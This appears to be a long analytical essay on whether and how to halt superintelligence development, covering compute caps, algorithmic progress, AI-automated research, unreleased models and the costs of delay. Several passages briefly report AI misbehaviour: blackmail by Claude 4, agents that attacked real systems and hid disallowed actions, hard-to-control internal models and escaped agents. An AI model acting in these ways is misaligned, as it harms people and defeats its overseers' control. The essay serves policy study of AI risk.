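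The two sides are therefore partly talking about different failures. Some failures first appear in a stronger model, but people can still notice and fix them, as with blackmail in Claude 4. A halt would delay learning from these. Other failures would happen only once an AI could succeed in taking control, and nobody can learn from those by trial and error, with or without a halt.

To prevent failures of the second kind, researchers need to predict how training carries over, and they could practise on existing models. For example, a team could develop a theory using models released up to 2024, predict how the same training would affect the models of 2026, and then check. If such predictions kept failing on the strongest models, that would support the view that researchers cannot learn enough without building stronger ones. Repeated success would greatly strengthen the case for research during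 a halt.

A halt that began now would leave researchers with more useful models to study than a halt in 2025 would have. Some existing models, acting as agents, have attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. Such models are harder to dismiss as too weak for researchers to learn about alignment from, but they are also more dangerous to leave in use.

### How far alignment becomes a political problem

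Supporters of avoidance sometimes describe the remaining problem as political. Aguirre calls political and social will "the key missing ingredient" in stopping AGI. Scher and colleagues say that companies that fear catastrophe but keep racing are stuck in a collective action problem, in which no company gains much by stopping alone.

They are right about the decision not to build superintelligence. A company can cancel a training run without a scientific discovery, and a law could require its competitors to do the same. Voluntary restraint is less dependable than a law. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. But according to the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends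 the change as necessary for flexibility.

Legislation would help with inspections too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risks from AI agents inside those companies. A law could require every developer to accept such an assessment.

Technical work cannot wait while the limits hold, because a law against dangerous AI has to define what is dangerous, and companies have to be able to tell whether they are breaking it. Cotra argues that understanding and managing the risk of losing control is still an open scientific problem. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so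 that other scientists can judge it and competitors can copy what works. Treaty inspectors would need the same science to enforce anything more complicated than a compute limit.

Political will also depends partly on technical evidence. Aguirre expects it to come from a widespread realisation of what AI development implies. Incidents like those of 2026 might prompt that realisation, but legislators' response will depend on whether they blame a badly configured test or the model. They would need alignment researchers to investigate which explanation is right.

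The problem also becomes less political as a plan permits more AI. MIRI's treaty comes closest to a purely political solution because its inspectors would mostly track chips and count operations. Aguirre and ControlAI would permit stronger systems, so their regulators would need to know much more about how each one behaves. Bengio and colleagues would not limit a system's intelligence, so their plan depends most on alignment research that nobody has completed yet.

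## Whether the limits can hold as AI improves

The inspectors in MIRI's treaty would mostly count operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer of them.

### How fast a fixed cap weakens

If the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a training run t years from now would achieve what a run 3^t times as large achieves today. MIRI's cap is 10^24 FLOP and Aguirre's is 10^27, a thousand times higher. Since 3^6.3 is about 1,000, developers who obeyed MIRI's cap could build after about 6.3 years what Aguirre's cap would allow today. After 20 years, the length of ControlAI's prohibition, 3^t would be about 3.5 billion.

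The 20-year figure is hard to believe as a forecast. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Dividing that by 3.5 billion leaves about 11 seconds of work for one H100 chip at half speed. In that time, a model with a billion parameters could train on only about a million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels. It's doubtful that any method could teach it what GPT-4 knew from so little text. The trend would presumably slow before then, but six years of it would be enough to undermine the cap.

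The threefold rate is also uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would be about 11 years before models trained under MIRI's cap could match those Aguirre's cap allows now. But the leading companies also have private methods, and large models may improve at a different rate, so threefold is still plausible.

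### Cheaper answers and better predictions

The price of using AI is falling much faster than this. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

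These figures measure what a user pays for an answer, while MIRI's cap limits the compute a developer uses for training. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. It would therefore be a mistake to replace 3 with 13 in the calculation and conclude that the cap would lose its thousandfold margin in 2.7 years. Prices and training compute can even move in opposite directions. Developers often train a smaller model for far longer than is efficient because it will be cheaper to run afterwards, which uses more training compute and lowers the price of each answer.

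OpenAI has published more direct evidence about training in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives figures for the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

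This doesn't mean that training methods are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of capability show no such break.

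The new figures therefore give some reason to fear that the threefold rate is too low, but they don't provide a better estimate. If the rate rose to tenfold a year, the cap would lose its thousandfold margin in three years.

Companies can also now afford training runs as large as Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, though they publish little about the compute behind their newest models. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so 10^27 would cost about a billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes the cost of serving customers. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped AI chips with the combined computing power of two million H100s. Running together at half speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^27 in under 12 days.

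### Why caps lead to limits on research

Aguirre and MIRI would both let an international agency lower the cap as methods improved. If methods improved threefold a year, the agency would have to divide the cap by three every year to keep the permitted level of ability constant. MIRI's cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which its monitoring is meant to start, after 4.2 years. After 6.3 years it would be 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 23 days. MIRI already doubts that governments could find every hidden site with 1,000 chips, and enforcing a cap of 10^21 FLOP would require them to find every chip.

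Lowering the cap could therefore work for several years, but it can work for decades only if training methods improve more slowly. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. Some people would evade the restriction, so how long the cap could work depends on how much progress continues. In the table, "half" means that two years of research under the ban achieve what one year achieves now.

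| Share of usual progress that continues | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^27 today | What 10^24 FLOP matches after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 3.5 × 10^33 |
| Half | 12.6 | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| A quarter | 25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| A tenth | 63 | 9 × 10^24 |

A ban that stopped half of all progress would still let developers far exceed Aguirre's cap within 20 years. If it stopped three-quarters, they would stay below the cap but could still train models well beyond GPT-4. So the ban could work even if some researchers broke it, but most would have to obey it.

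Patel and Han's results suggest that restricting AI research would be difficult. Most of the gain they measured came from better data, so a ban that covered only new algorithms would miss it. Officials would also have to restrict choosing and filtering text, which looks much like ordinary data processing. The experiments can also be very small. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of what MIRI would allow without monitoring, and one H100 could finish such a run in under six hours.

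But some methods are useful only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. People who could run only small experiments might never discover how good it was, and nobody under MIRI's cap could get the full benefit. Patel and Han likewise think that improvements in model design have mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. A cap would probably slow the progress in training methods and model design that weakens it, so the top row of the table is likely too pessimistic.

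Another option is to limit loss instead of compute. Better methods would not weaken this limit as they would a compute limit, because they lower the loss. Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how a voluntary slowdown would work, with each company promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

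Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

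OpenAI has already seen effort shift in this way inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August. In the following week, researchers used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but about 85% of what this freed went to other models. A loss limit would also require inspectors to test the unfinished model, which they can't do without the company's help. Loss may therefore be more useful for deciding how far to lower a compute cap than for replacing the cap.

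### Whether AI already automates AI research

MIRI wanted a halt before anyone built AGI that could automate AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

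OpenAI's November figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), show rapid but uneven improvement. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Still, the median researcher would rather lose 30% of the team's compute than lose the agents.

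AI research at OpenAI is still far from fully automated. People set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to train a larger model. According to the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A simple model published on METR's *Notes* page in February projects 99% automation of AI research by around 2032.

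People also disagree about how much the agents speed up progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research, and that full automation is closer than he had believed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) is more doubtful, because OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and its agents were still poor. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, but the gain may have come from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did a year earlier, rather than from its agents.

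Whether it is too late for a halt depends on the point at which a plan was meant to impose one. ControlAI's rule against AIs improving other AIs would already forbid much of OpenAI's daily work. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that a runaway in AI capability had "arguably" begun. MIRI's threshold is further off, since agents cannot yet replace human researchers. Davidson considers a runaway far from inevitable even after AI research is fully automated, because researchers might run short of compute for experiments. If he is right, a cap on compute would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

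MIRI's ban on research works best while violators have to recruit scarce experts, and AI agents reduce that need well before they can work alone. Suppose a ban would have cut progress to a tenth of its usual rate, but agents doubled the output of everyone who broke it. Progress would continue at a fifth of the usual rate, and after 20 years training would be 81 times as efficient as today instead of nine times. MIRI's halt could still work if it began now, but it would have to deal with the agents that already exist.

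### Models that already exist

A ban on training does not affect finished models, because people can use them without training anything. Many of these models also can't be recalled, because people have already downloaded their weights. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading ones. Even if every government banned training tomorrow, anyone with a copy of Kimi could keep using it as an agent and write better software around it.

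Anthropic and OpenAI also have stronger models that they have not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that staff at both companies doubt whether their strongest internal models can ever be safe to release. Some of Mills's more than two dozen sources said the models had been hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*, lists the three options that staff are debating: keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to fewer customers, or stop training stronger models.

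If governments signed MIRI's draft agreement today, its exemption for existing models would apparently let Anthropic and OpenAI keep their unreleased ones and use them for any research the agreement still allowed. A company that took the third option and stopped training would be in the same position. It would avoid building a more dangerous model but would still have to contain the one it had.

To limit use, governments would first have to make companies declare their unreleased models and guard the weights against theft. A regulator would then decide who could run each model and for what purpose. Counting chips would not be enough to enforce this, because the same agent on the same chips can repair a hospital's software or improve a training method. Someone would have to examine the work itself, probably with the help of other AIs, and that work would include customers' private data. Aguirre's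 cap on running speed would not require reading anyone's data, but a company might get around it by running many separate copies.

Nobody could enforce such rules on every home computer, but governments might still be able to control large-scale use. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a secret laboratory with 100 researchers would need about $60 million of AI a year. A cloud provider that checked its customers would probably notice a bill that large, and a laboratory that used its own chips would need a large site that inspectors might find.

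Falling prices matter more here than for the cap on training. If the price of the same work kept falling 13-fold a year, the laboratory's annual bill would drop from $60 million to about $360,000 in two years. Limits on chips and research would slow this fall, but perhaps not in time. A limit on operations per second would also leave some of the growth in what chips can do unrestricted. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips.

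The case for limiting use is strongest for unreleased models, because only a few companies have them and they are the most useful for AI research. A government would find it much easier to limit their use before anyone stole or released their weights than to control models already on the internet.

### How much time a leaky halt buys

Defenders of a halt can accept most of this and still argue that a halt would buy time. Without one, companies benefit from both better methods and more compute. Suppose their training compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, while methods improve threefold. Together these make training 12 times as powerful each year, so a thousandfold gain takes 2.8 years. If training compute were capped but research were not, the same gain would take 6.3 years. If a research ban also halved the pace of progress in methods, it would take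 12.6 years.

MIRI's cap would add to this delay because it is lower than the compute used to train many existing models. Training methods would have to improve for years before new models could match the old ones. During those years, the strongest AI would be one built before the halt, and researchers could study it while it stayed the same.

Advanced chips remain concentrated, and the largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. To match the leading American companies in secret, a state would have to build and hide a data centre far bigger than Horinger.

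Cheating would be more dangerous if one capable government did most of it than if many small groups each broke the rules a little, because none of those groups would get far ahead. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in a year, close to what Aguirre estimates for GPT-4. If better methods made training a thousand times as efficient, a year's work at that site would achieve as much as 1.6 × 10^28 operations do today, which is 16 times Aguirre's cap. The site would be tiny compared with those of today's leading companies, but under a halt those companies would no longer be competing with it.

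## What is lost by delaying or never building superintelligence

Even if nobody broke a halt, it would delay or prevent the benefits people want from advanced AI, which might cure diseases, end poverty and make other dangers easier to manage. Critics of avoidance say it mistakes a means for the goal, which is for people's lives to go well, and that not building superintelligence is worth something only if it helps with that. Aguirre, ControlAI and MIRI could all accept this, but they have written far more about the danger of superintelligence than about what would be lost without it.

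In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of this definition covers a civilisation that survives comfortably but never advances much beyond its present state. If most of what humanity could achieve depends on superintelligence, a ban that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe.

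Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that ten billion people could live around each, so every second of delay in settling them would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically hasten or delay technology by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that future. He added that speed matters much more to anyone who cares mainly about existing people, because those people have to live long enough to benefit.

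### The cost for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. A generous assumption is that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it was built. In that case, a 20-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 15% of the people now alive, or 1.2 billion. For people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 15 percentage points.

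A slightly smaller cut is enough if some risk remains at the end, because some of those who died waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let p be the risk now, q the risk after the delay, and d the share of people who die in the meantime. Waiting saves lives if:

(1 − d) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

The table uses d = 15%.

| Risk if built now | Risk after 20 years must be below | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
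| 10% | Waiting cannot pay | |
| 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| 25% | 11.8% | 13.2 points |
| 50% | 41.2% | 8.8 points |
| 90% | 88.2% | 1.8 points |

On these assumptions, if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, which Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, a 20-year delay would lead to the deaths of more people alive today than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely. To defend such a delay, they would have to count future generations or expect smaller benefits from superintelligence. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely needs only a small reduction in risk to justify a delay, because people who will probably die in a catastrophe lose little by waiting.

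There are good reasons to expect a smaller benefit. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that he thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up science, but that some observations take a long time. Testing whether a drug protects people for ten years takes at least ten years, however clever the trial's designer. If superintelligence prevented only a third of deaths during the 20 years, the delay would need to cut the risk by about five percentage points to be worthwhile.

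### How long it pays to wait

In a more detailed model, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were now or never, building it now would raise life expectancy unless the chance that it would kill everyone exceeded 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

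People can also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom calculates the delay that gives people now alive the most years of life:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
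| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays pay only if the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If research is very slow, people die waiting for little benefit, and if it is very fast, they needn't wait long. The formula behind the table is:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Bostrom sets m at 2.5%, the constant rate at which people live an average of 40 more years.

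That rate gives the right average but puts too many deaths in the early years. Only about 0.75% of people now die each year, because so many are young. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. At 1%, it would be about nine years. Bostrom's case for short delays therefore depends heavily on how he spreads deaths over time.

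In another version, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished AGI to study, then slows as they run out of easy problems. The best policy is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI doubts that anyone could safely hold and study such a system. If MIRI is right, the burst of safety progress would come too late, so it would stop much earlier.

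Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy. In them, a 20% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of a fifth of humanity. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people care about later generations and would refuse even a 1% risk of apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. But Bostrom points out that people who are old or seriously ill have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon, and a majority could vote for a delay that those people would not survive.

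### Future generations, failed halts and permanent refusal

If future people count equally and the future lasts a billion years, a 20-year delay alone loses almost nothing, and reducing risk by two millionths of a percentage point would make up for it. A greater concern is that another disaster, which superintelligence might have prevented, could happen during the wait.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AI. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The chance that humanity survives both is highest after a delay of about 29 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to just under 1%. After that, each further year of waiting adds more risk from other disasters than it removes from AI. So even someone who cares about the distant future should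 eventually accept some risk from AI.

Some critics of *Astronomical Waste* reject this way of counting. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes giving extinction a special moral weight that people don't apply to medicine, housing or even war. Bostrom's definition also raises a difficulty, because an AI that replaced humanity might itself count as Earth-originating intelligent life. Whether its takeover would waste the future depends partly on whether its existence had value. Anyone who cares about humanity in particular would still regard the takeover as a catastrophe.

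These calculations assume that the halt lasts as long as planned and then ends. It could instead collapse early or never end. Suppose the risk is 25% now, would be 5% after a successful 20-year halt, and would be 30% if the halt collapsed after ten years and set off a race. The table shows how likely each failure, taken separately, could be before building superintelligence now became the better choice.

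| Failure | Limit for people now alive | Limit if future generations dominate |
|---|---|---|
| The halt collapses after ten years | 36% | 80% |
| The halt becomes permanent | 7% | 21% |

A member of the AI 2040 team estimated a 50% chance of collapse for Plan A. If the chance were that high, the halt in this example would be, on balance, bad for people now alive but good for their descendants.

The limits for permanent refusal depend on stronger assumptions. The first is based on valuing an ordinary life at about 3% of a 1,400-year one, and the second on assuming that humanity achieves nothing of lasting value without superintelligence. People with very good tools and a billion years might achieve a great deal, in which case much less would be lost by a permanent ban.

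It's also hard to make a ban last that long, because a ban with even a 1% chance of ending each year would almost certainly end within a thousand years. Bostrom worries most about a tightly enforced global agreement, because nobody could continue development elsewhere and the enforcement might grow into worldwide totalitarian rule. Each generation of leaders might also postpone the decision because they are healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

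### Waiting as an option

Aguirre argues that people who wait can still build superintelligence later, but people who build it too early may have no second chance. He admits in *Keep the Future Human* that waiting would delay cures for all diseases and calls this "a real cost". He writes that if people wait until it is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". However, if the wait lasts 20 years, 1.2 billion people now alive could die before they benefit.

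The option to build later is most valuable if people learn something while they wait. Suppose a design is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 50% risk, and nobody yet knows which. If developers built it now, people would on average have a 74% chance of surviving. If ten years of research revealed the risk, developers could build the design at once if the risk was 2%, or spend another ten years reducing it to 10% if it was 50%. Allowing for deaths during the delay, the average chance of surviving to benefit would rise to about 84%. If people learned nothing in the first ten years and developers then built it anyway, the chance would fall to 68%. A halt should therefore protect research that could help people decide when to end it.

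Aguirre also argues that people would lose little in the meantime, because tools can provide nearly everything they want from AI. But AI's mathematical results in 2026 mostly came from systems he would restrict. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, with a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of its run. At Google DeepMind, a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory.

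General models that work on hard problems for days are strong in all three of Aguirre's properties. They would need his strictest licence, and his compute caps might rule some of them out. His limits would therefore probably have delayed these proofs, but tools might still have found them. A person or a program can check a proof, and finding one requires no power to act in the world. Aguirre would allow a superhuman system that did only mathematics, but nobody knows how long developers would have taken to build one good enough to find these proofs.

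Scientific calculation fits Aguirre's limits better. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each take an expert up to about a day. A system that only answered such questions could be one of Aguirre's oracles, if it stayed under the compute caps and nobody could easily turn it into an agent.

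AlphaFold is a better example for Aguirre because it is narrow and biologists already use it. But its design drew on research on language models, so a ban on general AI research might have delayed AlphaFold too. MIRI's restrictions on research therefore put future tools at more risk than Aguirre's limits on finished systems do. The results of 2026 support a modest version of his claim, that tools can deliver a lot, especially where people can check the answers, but that some discoveries would come later.

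### Resilience instead of prohibition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the choice between building superintelligence and banning it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new methods. If so, no single launch would save or kill everyone, and the benefits lost and the risk avoided by delaying would both be much smaller.

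They worry more about people who use AI for crime, war or exploitation. They want societies to become resilient, or better able to absorb harm and recover, through secure software, public reporting of accidents and many independent defenders. Limiting AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and might leave society too dependent on each company if one failed. They favour open models partly for this reason, but accept that open models would be dangerous if an uncontrollable superintelligence were possible. They therefore doubt that governments can find a good compromise between building resilience and restricting who can develop AI.

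The speed of AI's progress in 2026 doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is mainly about how quickly people put new abilities to use. So far, people have also been able to recover from the attacks by escaped agents. But resilience depends on having time to recover, and MIRI's central fear is a failure that leaves no time for that. Better defences against hacking and disease would be useful whoever is right. But governments have to choose between the two views when they decide whether to allow open release of the strongest models, because nobody can recall the weights if Narayanan and Kapoor turn out to be wrong.

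### A careful lead

Some developers accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think a careful company should stay in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds.

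Amodei nevertheless concluded in September that developers must improve their models more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had backed a slowdown. By November Amodei was also proposing laws, including what *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everybody does their job.

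A company that slows down alone can only do so until a rival catches up. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it ends by itself and needs no new system of enforcement, but he puts the present lead at a few months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Both periods are very short if alignment research needs decades.

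*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a year's pause in development would change the risk of catastrophe. It covers the period from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. If a company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while still using its spare computing power for safety, the risk falls to 2%. A year's pause without safety research lowers the risk by less than five percentage points, and that assumes catching up quickly afterwards creates no extra danger.

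The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without any safety research, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the limit Gan sets, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes about 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, or about 17 months in total. This fits within the 30 months available, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no schedule could meet both the limit on risk and the deadline. The company would then have to accept more risk, let its rival catch up, or persuade the rival to stop as well.
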